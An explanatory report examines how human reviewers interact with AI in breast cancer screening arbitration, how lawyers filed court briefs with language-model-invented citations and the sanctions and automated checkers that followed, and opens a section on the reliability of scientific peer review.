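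Google built the program and employs several of the study's authors. It trained the arbitrators, using a ten-minute video and 100 example cases, and it used 10,000 of each centre's other cases to help set the threshold at which the program recommends a recall. Warren and colleagues point out that the company would do the same before a real installation. Public money paid for the study, and the research team had agreed in advance how to choose the threshold. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Google's own account of the work, Xi and Golden (2026) acknowledge the dismissal of correct machine findings as an "associated downside" of arbitration.

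### The 93 dismissed cancers

Arbitrators overruled the program on 93 women who had cancer or were diagnosed with it later. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

To find out why, Warren and colleagues compared the program's boxes with the true location of the tumour, which experts had marked for 84 of the women:

- In 24 women the program had marked the cancer and nothing else.
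- In 20 it had marked the cancer along with at least one harmless area.
- Four women had more than one cancer, and it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36 it had marked only the wrong place.

In those 36 cases the program gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Arbitrators who looked at the box and saw healthy tissue were right about that spot, but wrongly concluded that the woman did not have cancer. It would be unfair to blame them, and wrong to credit the program with having seen the cancer.

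The same problem affects the figures before arbitration. On its own, the program flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers and 29% of those with next-round cancers. If a flag counts only when the box is in the right place, the figures fall to 16% and 15%. So the large lead that human–AI pairs had before arbitration includes many findings that arbitrators had no good way to use.

Some of the misplaced flags must be due to chance. The program marked something in 7% of women without cancer, so it would also mark harmless spots in some women who had a hidden tumour elsewhere. At that rate, chance could account for nearly half of the misplaced flags. The program's design may account for others. It scores each suspicious spot partly on features of the whole set of images, so something unusual in one place could raise the score of a harmless spot in another.

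Misplaced marks are common in other software too. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) looked at 46 interval cancers in women screened with a three-dimensional form of mammography. The AI had marked the right place in 16 and the wrong place in 11. Yet of the seven studies of AI errors reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024), only one reported errors of location.

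In more than half of the 84 cases, however, the program had marked a cancer correctly and the arbitrators overruled it. Earlier images may be part of the reason. Three-quarters of the 93 women had images from a previous screening, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with an AI opinion. The arbitrators could compare the old images with the new ones, which the program could not do. If a spot had looked the same three years earlier, they had some reason to think it harmless, and they knew the program had not taken this into account.

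False boxes may also have led readers to dismiss correct ones, since a reader who sees that two of three boxes are false is likely to doubt the third. The dismissed cancer cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all the cancer cases.

Arbitrators correctly overruled the program about a woman without cancer 2,307 times, compared with the 93 losses. This was 74% of the cases where the program had raised a false alarm. Counting the first reader's false alarms as well, arbitration spared roughly 3,900 healthy women a recall in the human–AI process. A screening programme that recalled everyone flagged by either the reader or the AI would have recalled about 117 more women with cancer, along with about 33 more healthy women for each of them. Not all of the 117 would have benefited, because further tests after the recall might have found nothing in a woman whose tumour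 became visible two years later.

### Which cancers machines and people miss

A second reader helps most when it misses different cancers from the first (the case of low or negative covariance described in the section on several programs doing the same task). Researchers have therefore tried to find out which kinds of cancer human and machine readers each tend to miss.

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 cancers missed by a commercial program and 11 missed by human readers. Fourteen radiologists described the images. The cancers that the program missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that the human readers missed. The cancers missed by human readers more often contained calcifications (small calcium deposits that are sometimes a sign of cancer), and the radiologists more often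 rated these cancers very likely to be malignant, but neither of these two differences was statistically significant.

These 26 cancers are only weak evidence that people overlook large, obvious tumours while machines overlook small, faint ones. The sample is very small, and the radiologists often disagreed about what they saw. The definitions were also loose. A cancer counted as missed by humans if even one of the several people who read the mammogram passed it as normal.

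A larger German study found a different pattern. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added another company's program to ordinary double reading for 15,356 women. The three readers together found 115 cancers, of which two radiologists would have found 105 and the program found 102. The program found 36 of the 39 tumours of up to about a centimetre, while the average radiologist found 28. It also found 13 of the 14 lobular cancers, which often distort the surrounding tissue without forming a clear lump, while the average radiologist found 7.

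The software missed 13 cancers, all of which the radiologists caught. Four were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and three of those had received low risk scores. The nine invasive cancers that only the software caught were all of a slow-growing type, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge the concern that some of these might never have harmed the women. The numbers are too small to show a general pattern, but a screening programme that replaced a radiologist with this software might find more cancers in total and fewer of the most dangerous ones.

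The two studies' findings on small tumours differ, perhaps because the studies tested different software and because van Winkel and colleagues selected only difficult cases. A hospital can't assume that its own program will have the weaknesses that researchers found in another.

Some of a program's weaknesses depend on the mammography machine rather than the tumour. Fewer than 1% of the images used to train Google's program came from Siemens machines. In Warren's study, the human–AI process was 5.7 percentage points less sensitive than two humans for women scanned on those machines, though this group included only 35 cancers. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) reports a similar dependence on equipment across several sites and manufacturers. A program that performs poorly on images from one make of machine will make a systematic error at every centre that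 uses the program with that make.

### Too much trust and too little

For years the main worry about AI in radiology was automation bias. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied how a program's suggested ratings affected radiologists' performance. Citing that work, Lehnen and colleagues warn that knowing the program's result during the first reading may bias radiologists, which is especially dangerous if the program gives low scores to aggressive cancers. Radiologists can also stop searching too soon when they agree with the program. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who finds a tumour where the AI has marked one, feels the job is done, and overlooks a second abnormality in the other breast.

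More recent studies of double reading have found the opposite tendency. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the first opinion came from an AI program or from one of five other radiologists, and whether to tell the second reader which it was. AI and human opinions appeared as identical boxes, so second readers could not tell them apart by appearance.

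When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if that opinion came from the program. Readers also made more corrections when they knew who had given the first opinion (19.1% of cases) than when they didn't (13.6%). They were best at rejecting the program's more obvious false alarms, correcting 63% of those caused by large harmless calcifications but only 21% of those caused by harmless masses.

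This scrutiny did not make up for a weaker first reader. The final decision was right in 80.8% of readings that started with the program and 85.0% of those that started with a radiologist, because the program raised so many false alarms. Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the program had correctly marked. The paper's table of outcomes lists only 13 dismissed cancers in all, so they apparently never dismissed a cancer that a human colleague had found. Cancer was far more common in the cohort than in a normal screening population, and one author works for the software's maker, though the result was unfavorable to the software.

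A much larger Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, supports the same conclusion. Two radiologists and a program each independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and any case flagged by at least one of them went to a consensus discussion, which works much like arbitration. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, in the initial results, one radiologist and the program found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. But the results also led the researchers to worry that radiologists agreed with the program too much when it was wrong and too little when it was right.

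Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (2025), then compared what happened to cases according to who had flagged them:

| Flagged by | Cases flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
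| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Women were three times as likely to be recalled after the consensus discussion if the lone flag came from a radiologist rather than the AI, even though those recalls were much less likely to reveal cancer. This suggests prejudice against the machine but doesn't quite prove it, because the 86 women recalled after an AI flag may have been the only ones whose images showed anything convincing, and the other 1,800 may have had nothing wrong with them. Researchers would need to know how many of those 1,800 later developed cancer to tell whether the decisions were too strict.

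Of the 629 cases that both radiologists flagged but the program did not, 9 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the 632 that the program and only one radiologist flagged, 61 did. Two radiologists often raise the same false alarms, so their agreement is weaker evidence of cancer than one might think. A screening programme that gives more weight to agreement between two radiologists than to agreement between a radiologist and the program may therefore have the weighting backwards.

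The two kinds of misplaced trust probably arise in different situations. A radiologist who gets the program's suggestion before making up her mind may adopt it. An arbitrator may dismiss a flag raised only by the program because she knows that a qualified colleague saw nothing in the same images, and she knows from experience that such flags are nearly always false. In ScreenTrustCAD, about 1% of them led to a cancer diagnosis.

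Arbitration can discard the findings that justify using a machine. The program adds most to detection when it finds cancers that people can't easily see, but arbitrators are least likely to accept those findings.

### A trial in which the machine had no vote

Sweden's MASAI trial used AI differently, with better results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The program gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) reports that one radiologist read the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also showed the radiologists its findings.

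The final results appeared in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, but the result is also compatible with no reduction. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

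*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, reports that the number of readings fell by 44% while detection at screening rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the recall rate was only slightly higher with AI (2.2%) than without (2.0%), and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

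Most of the rise in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel views the extra detections favourably because most of these cancers were invasive but small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

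The obvious danger in MASAI's design is that a cancer with a low score gets only one human reader. *Performance across different versions* examines Norwegian data in which the version of the program used in MASAI gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers. Losing the second reader on lower-scoring images does not seem to have mattered much in MASAI, since interval cancers did not increase. The radiologists knew the scores, so they could concentrate on the images that most needed attention.

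We can learn little from these results about how arbitrators treat machine findings. In Warren's study the program took the place of a reader, and its recommendation to recall was a formal vote that someone else had to accept or overrule. In MASAI the program determined how many people would read the images and showed them where to look, but only people recommended recalls. A radiologist who disagreed with one of the program's marks could ignore it, and nobody else then reviewed the disagreement.

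The trial also compared whole groups of women, so it can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores. Even if radiologists wrongly ignored many correct marks, the AI group could still have done better because other marks led them to cancers they would have missed on their own. MASAI also used a different company's program from the one in Warren's study. It is the wrong experiment for a health service to cite in support of replacing its second reader.

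### Redesigning arbitration

The simplest change would be to let some machine findings bypass arbitration. Warren and colleagues suggest sending a woman straight to recall when the program is very confident. This would keep arbitrators from dismissing its best findings, but the screening programme would first have to establish that high confidence corresponds to cancer at the spot the program marks, using its own equipment and patients. When Google's program ran at 12 NHS sites without affecting care, Kelly and colleagues found that its threshold needed recalibrating because the images differed from the historical ones.

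Another option is to keep both human readers and add the program as a third, as Lehnen and colleagues did. This keeps every cancer the human readers catch, including the four aggressive ones that the program missed. But finding the ten additional cancers required 861 more case discussions and 149 more recalls, in a profession that is already short of staff. Lehnen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which one radiologist separately reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged, instead of taking them to a consensus meeting, and cancer detection rose by 7%.

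The program could also assist the arbitrators instead of competing with a human reader. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* (2021) applied AI scores to abnormalities that human readers had already recalled. At one threshold, the scores would have prevented 30% of the false alarms but lowered sensitivity from 96.7% to 91.1%. This arrangement also can't find cancers that both human readers missed, and finding those was the main attraction of a machine reader.

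Arbitrators might accept more of the program's correct findings if it explained them better. Google's program drew boxes without showing how confident it was about each or what kind of abnormality it had found. Warren and colleagues recommend showing both, reducing the number of false boxes, and having the program compare current images with earlier ones. In the survey after their study, 12 of 21 arbitrators called the program unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications, and 12 because of how it handled cases with earlier images.

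But explanations could at best have helped with the 48 women whose cancer the program had marked correctly. For the 36 in whom it had marked only the wrong place, an accurate explanation would have made the arbitrators more certain that the marked tissue was healthy. A persuasive one might have led to a recall, but the doctors would then have examined healthy tissue and could have sent the woman home with false reassurance.

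Training may help in both directions. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before the study. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers what eventually happened to the women whose AI flags they dismissed, so that readers learn which kinds of finding to take seriously. Without this feedback, readers see false alarms straight away but almost never hear about cancers they wrongly dismissed.

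Earlier follow-up is the most promising way to deal with findings that nobody can interpret. Arbitrators could invite the woman back for another mammogram after, say, one year, instead of having to choose between an immediate recall and a three-year wait. They would not have to accept the program's finding or even know what had triggered it. A repeat mammogram also covers the whole breast, so it could find a cancer even if the program's original box was in the wrong place.

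A flag from the program indicates a higher risk of cancer even when arbitrators dismiss it. According to Warren's figures, they dismissed the flag for about 2,400 women. Cancer came to light within 39 months in 93 of these women (3.9%), compared with about 0.8% of all the women whom the human–AI process did not recall.

Nobody has shown that an extra mammogram would catch these cancers early enough to matter. A conference abstract in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session* gives some reason for hope. A program correctly located 158 of 400 cancers on images taken a year before diagnosis, when radiologists had seen nothing. But everyone in the study had cancer, so it can't show how many healthy women would have had to come back early. The extra appointment would mean a year of worry and a small additional dose of radiation for those women.

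The UK's EDITH trial will compare several AI tools at 30 sites, according to *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload*. If its organisers record every machine finding that people dismiss and follow the women concerned for several years, they could find out whether early follow-up is worthwhile. The extra mammograms would take a modest amount of staff time. In Warren's study, two readers for each of 2,400 extra mammograms would have meant 4,800 readings, about a tenth of the 45,602 that the program saved.

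## Invented citations in court filings

American judges decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so a brief has to cite decisions that support its argument. Courts have long relied on three groups to catch bad citations. The lawyer who signs the brief vouches for it, the opponent has a motive to attack it, and the judge's staff can look up the cases. All three can miss cases invented by a language model, because people who read a brief for its argument seldom ask whether the cases in it exist.

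### How a model produces a case that does not exist

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) explains the standard citation format with the example "*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 in a series of law reports, and the relevant passage is on page 767. The brackets give the court and the year.

A language model has processed enough legal citations to reproduce their format perfectly, but the format doesn't determine which volume and page belong to which case. When few documents mention a decision, the model is probably guessing, and it supplies a plausible name and number. Users often encourage this by asking for a brief that cites relevant cases, which assumes that such cases exist. The model also writes the citation as a continuation of the argument, so an invented case can fit the argument better than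 any real one.

Many false citations mix real and invented parts. A New York lawyer cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C., LLC, 908 F.3d 49". A real *Himmelstein* decision addresses the point he was arguing, but the other party has a different name, and page 49 of volume 908 is in the middle of an opinion about a criminal conviction.

Before language models, courts had little reason to look for invented citations. Liu and colleagues found one in a case from 2009 but describe fabrication in that period as rare. Lawyers were far more likely to misread a real case, overstate what it decided or copy its details wrongly. In federal appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, Liu and colleagues found "216 F.3d 659" where the lawyer meant "276 F.3d 659", and "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. A reader can still find the right case from the parts of these citations that are correct. A full citation also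 used to be decent evidence that somebody had looked the case up.

### Reviews in which nobody opened the cases

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, who was defending a company in a New York trademark suit, filed a brief that cited 60 cases. Fourteen of them did not exist, according to Judge Failla's February 2026 sanctions opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. Feldman never checked the citations himself, but he testified that he had put the brief through three rounds of machine review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used the citation checker Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again".

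Feldman suggested that the reviews had introduced the errors. Failla found this incoherent and accepted only that AI had invented the cases, so it remains unclear whether the three reviews missed the false citations, created some of them or even took place as Feldman described. But by his own account, Feldman added two more reviews and no one to open the cases. Three programs that judge whether a citation looks right can all approve the same fake if it is in the right form, which would be a common-mode failure.

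Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, found the errors within two days. He emailed Feldman a list of at least thirteen non-existent cases and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. When Feldman failed to correct the brief, MacMull told the court. Feldman's written response to the judge contained another false quotation, along with a passage about scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. His next letter was so much clumsier that the judge examined both documents more closely. The filing after that cited the non-existent *Himmelstein* case.

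The Illinois case had more human reviewers. A jury had awarded $24 million to two children poisoned by lead paint in a Chicago Housing Authority apartment, and the Authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, was trying to overturn the verdict. According to the sanctions order, *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025), Danielle Malaty, a partner at the firm, used ChatGPT for research and drafting and cited a non-existent case, *Mack v. Anderson*. She knew that ChatGPT could "hallucinate" but said she had not realised that it could make up whole cases. She also expected her work to go through several layers of review.

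Three other partners were due to review the motion. The lead counsel, Larry Mason, signed it after what he called "a final look-through" for typos and factual accuracy. He told the court that nobody expected him to check the more than 58 cases it cited. He had relied on the co-head of the firm's appeals group to lead the drafting, and on a firm policy that he understood to forbid using AI. Every reviewer could assume that somebody else had checked the citations, just as nurses verifying a dose may each rely on the other.

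Judge Thomas Cushing thought any reasonable inquiry would have included reading *Mack*, though he took seriously the argument that Mason could not be expected to read every case. *Mack* was a newly discovered, favourable decision on the central dispute about evidence, which Mason had lost repeatedly at trial. This suggests that a reviewer with little time should start with the most helpful case that nobody on the team has heard of.

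The plaintiffs' lawyer reported in May 2025 that he could not find *Mack*. Eight weeks later, Mason told the court three times that the problem was limited to one case. The plaintiffs then identified fourteen places where the motion cited cases for things they did not decide. For instance, the motion claimed that the Illinois Supreme Court had approved a reduction in damages in a case where it had refused one. Goldberg Segalla attributed only two non-existent cases, *Mack* and one in an earlier motion, to Malaty's use of AI, so the cause of many of the other errors is uncertain. The plaintiffs' lawyer spent 59.5 hours uncovering the errors, and Cushing wrote that none of them would have come to light without that work.

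*Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes an order that Judge Jerry Edwards issued in Louisiana in May 2026. A lawyer named Wilkins had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write a brief. His law clerk, the first human check, reviewed the draft and found invented quotations. Wilkins showed Claude the errors, asked it to correct them, and filed the new version without reading it. The court itself found more inventions in that version.

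Wilkins seems to have assumed that the second draft was the first draft with its known errors removed. A junior lawyer who learns that a quotation is false will normally copy the correct words from the decision. A model without access to the decision can only write another plausible quotation, so a corrected draft needs the same check as a new one. Wilkins has since promised that "a human with a law degree" will check every citation and quotation before filing.

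Reading a brief carefully is no substitute for looking up its cases, because invented citations may look correct. In another Illinois matter, included in a list of court orders compiled by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a lawyer explained that he had not reviewed the AI-generated citations because he saw nothing "wrong" with them.

Opposing lawyers can also fail as a check. In the Mississippi case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the judge ordered all four lawyers, from both sides, to explain invented citations. Two admitted using AI, and the other two admitted signing documents without checking the sources, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026).

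Judges' own offices have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity in drafting. Both said their orders had gone out without the usual review. An invented citation in an order could do more harm than one in a brief, because lawyers and other courts may rely on it.

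### What a count of detected cases leaves out

The best-known count is the researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which listed 1,455 cases when he updated it on 17 May 2026. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), a note on a personal website, put the total at 1,545 on 4 June. A year earlier, Willison (2025) had reported 116 cases.

Charlotin's list includes decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which a judge's use of AI was alleged but unconfirmed. He excludes mere allegations by the parties and says that the list does not cover all false citations. It probably omits invented citations in briefs that lawyers withdrew after an opponent's email, citations that nobody looked up, and citations that a judge noticed but did not mention because other issues decided the case.

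The twelvefold rise in a year could come from more people filing invented citations, more opponents checking for them, or more judges writing about what they find. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many filings people draft with AI. A court could estimate the rate by checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

Liu and colleagues measured how often models invent citations. They gave eight successive versions of free ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or the reference belonged to a different case. The rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. A brief with 60 citations would contain, on average, fewer than one false citation at the lowest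 rate and about four at the latest rate. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

These figures apply to free models, which people without lawyers are especially likely to use. Specialised research tools search real legal documents before answering, but they still err 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 study cited in the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Their error rates are not comparable with the figures for free models because they include wrong statements about real cases.

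### Sanctions, disclosure and signatures

Courts have mostly responded by punishing offenders after the fact. The penalties vary widely:

| Case | Who found the errors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Opposing lawyers and the court | $5,000 fine; letters to the client and to judges named in the fake opinions |
| *Jordan*, Illinois, 2025 | Opposing lawyer | $10,000 from lead counsel and $49,500 from the firm; parts of the motion struck out |
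| *Flycatcher*, New York, 2026 | Another defendant's lawyer | Judgment against the client; Feldman to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs |
| *Brooks*, Louisiana, 2026 | The court | $1,000 fine |
| *Withers*, Mississippi, 2026 | The court | All four lawyers removed from the case |

The case for sanctions is that checking whether a citation exists takes a few minutes, and lawyers who skip it should be penalized. But deterrence depends on lawyers expecting to get caught, and some offended despite plenty of warning. Feldman cited a non-existent case while the judge was already considering whether to punish him. Malaty had written articles about lawyers' use of AI. Cushing wrote that earlier sanctions had "not stemmed the tide", though nobody knows how many more false citations there would have been without them. A severe sanction can also fall on the wrong person, as when Feldman's client lost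 the case by default because of his conduct.

Sanctions may do more good by paying those who detect the errors. The National Law Review (2026) reports that Judge Failla's fee award compensated the lawyer who uncovered Feldman's fake citations, in part because courts depend on lawyers to point out such errors. She reduced the fees by 10%, largely because of Feldman's limited means. Such awards make use of what opponents know, much as appeals in Shavell's account rely on losing parties to report mistakes. They help little when the opponent has no lawyer or has been equally careless.

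Some courts have instead required people to disclose that they used AI. A judge can use disclosures to decide which briefs to examine first, but they don't identify the false citations, and they become less informative as more lawyers use AI for routine drafting. The signer may not know what to disclose. Ropes & Gray describes a Louisiana case from October 2025 in which a brief had gone through ChatGPT or a similar program without the responsible lawyer's knowledge.

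On 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) amended the state's rule on signatures so that anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on 15 June and applies both to lawyers and to people without lawyers. Courts can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The court also barred lower courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy, because these had differed from court to court.

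The Florida rule is better targeted than a disclosure rule because it covers false citations whatever their source. It is also stricter than the general promise that a filing has good grounds, which signers make only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The promise required by the Florida rule has no such qualification, so someone in Mason's position would find it harder to argue that he had reasonably trusted his colleagues.

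But a signature does not guarantee that the lawyer has read the cases. Lawyers in federal court already had a duty to read the authorities they cite, and Feldman signed anyway. Mason's signature was even less of a check, because his assistant filed documents from a template that already contained it. Courts could ask for evidence that the lawyer has checked each citation, such as a link to the decision in a public database. Copies would be weaker evidence, because they can be invented too. When the court in *Mata v. Avianca* asked about the missing cases, the lawyers supplied purported copies of the opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

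### Automated checks on whether a case exists

Looking up citations is repetitive work that suits a machine. To test how well AI systems do it, Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called LePhantomCite. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, early enough that language models were unlikely to have written them. They added 300 statements about what particular cases had decided, written by language models for an earlier study. They checked these statements against Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and judged only 42 correct. The full set contains 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with errors.

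The tested systems were agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and read the decisions they found. Most ran in the researchers' own software, which kept a running record of whether each item was correct, false or undecided and stopped after 30 steps. Claude Code, a commercial agent, used its own software. The upper rows show the share of planted errors that three of the systems caught in the 390 test examples, and the last row shows how many of their warnings were justified:

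| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference belong to different cases | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page within the case | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |
| All errors | 84.4% | 66.9% | 62.8% |
| Warnings that were justified | 40.8% | 16.9% | 76.1% |

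GPT-5 missed the fewest errors, but most of its warnings were false. If the test examples had their proportional share of the errors, it raised about one false warning per example. At that rate, it would raise roughly 18 false warnings on a brief with 60 citations, compared with about 3 from Claude Code. A law clerk with many briefs to screen might prefer Claude Code even though it misses more errors. Without access to searches, GPT-5 caught far fewer of the errors (58.2%).

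The perfect scores on non-existent cases are partly due to Liu and colleagues' use of law report series that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". A checker could reject these citations without looking for the case. When language models invent a citation, they usually name a real series. If the invented reference belongs to another case, as in *Himmelstein*, a lookup will reveal the mismatch. If it leads nowhere, the checker has to decide whether the case is fake or the database is incomplete.

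About 10% of the distinct citations in the briefs were missing from CourtListener, mostly because they used reference numbers from Westlaw or its competitor Lexis. The test examples included 132 such citations, all genuine. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 87 of them false, GPT-5 labeled 33 false, and Claude Code labeled 14 false. The benchmark did not include invented citations with plausible Westlaw numbers, so it doesn't measure how often a cautious checker would accept one.

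GPT-5 also often repeated a search that had found nothing instead of concluding that the citation was false, and it ran out of steps in 29.5% of examples. The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations, while the longest brief in the collection had more than 1,000.

A better model would not fix the gaps in the database. Many free copies of decisions lack the official page numbers, which explains much of the poor performance on page references. People without lawyers face the same obstacle because they often can't afford a commercial database. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, and a Canadian tribunal has remarked that verifying a case there takes only a simple search.

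In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the research, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts screen documents at or before filing. This would suit the existence check, because a false warning does little harm at that stage. The court could send the filer a list of the cases it couldn't find and ask where to find them. The filer could answer in minutes if a case was real but obscure, or withdraw an invented one before an opponent spent 59.5 hours on it.

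### Whether the case supports the claim

Checking that each cited case exists would have caught only a small part of the trouble in *Magee v. New Balance*, an Arkansas case from December 2025. According to Ropes & Gray, a man representing himself used AI to write a response that cited 30 cases. He allegedly misstated what 27 of them had decided and attributed invented quotations to 23, but only two of the cases were fabricated. Lawyers make these errors too. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court reprimanded a former federal prosecutor for an AI-drafted brief that contained fabricated quotations and misstated what courts had decided on points of law.

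Quotations are relatively easy to check once somebody has the full decision, because ordinary software can search it for the exact words. It is harder to check whether a decision supports a claim, because the words may appear in a dissent or in the court's summary of an argument that it went on to reject. Lawyers also legitimately disagree about how far a decision extends. Even with deliberately altered holdings, a second legal expert agreed with 38 of 40 sampled labels in LePhantomCite and considered the other two borderline.

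GPT-5's score of 83.2% on unsupported claims probably overstates how well it would do in practice. About 258 of the benchmark's 416 unsupported claims came from the added set of 300 statements, 86% of which were wrong. A checker that rejected every statement in that set would have caught all 258. Liu and colleagues created the other errors by using a language model to alter holdings in real briefs, and those alterations may be cruder than the mistakes a model makes when trying to support an argument.

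*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) presents a benchmark for this harder check. It sorts 3,396 claims into those that a decision supports, those that it contradicts, and those that it does not address. The third class includes claims with a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence or the name of the trial judge, that is consistent with the case but appears nowhere in the decision. A checker that looks only for contradictions would accept these claims. To reject one, it has to establish that no part of the decision mentions the detail.

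For now, courts and law firms would do best to automate checks for nonexistent cases and altered quotations, and have people read the passages that matter most to the outcome. Filers could speed up that reading by quoting the passage they rely on beside each important claim. The opponent could then dispute the interpretation, which the adversarial system was designed for, without first having to establish whether the case exists.

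The need to read cited cases will probably grow. As more models search legal databases before they write, they should invent fewer cases, but they can still cite a real case for a claim it does not support. These errors are harder to notice and easier to defend as a difference of opinion, so Charlotin's count could fall while courts receive just as many false statements of law.

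## Peer review of scientific papers

A scientific paper relies on its references much as a legal brief does, but it has no opponent with a reason to attack them. A journal or conference sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who judge whether the work is sound and worth publishing. They normally see the paper but not the experiments behind it. Most of the evidence on how well peer review works on machine-written work comes from computer science, where leading conferences review full papers and count for as much as journals. Much of that evidence comes from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

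### How much reviewers catch in human work

Schroter and colleagues (2008), in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, tested how well reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, found planted errors. They took three reports of randomised trials, removed anything that identified the authors, and added nine major errors to each. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, they asked 607 reviewers to take part, and the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages from 2.58 to 3.0, with at least 418 reviewers for each paper.

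Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If each misses 70% of the major errors and their failures are independent, three reviewers together miss 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). They will miss more if some errors are hard for every reviewer to spot. Training reviewers seems to help little. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise.

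Reviewers in machine learning may do no better. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted.

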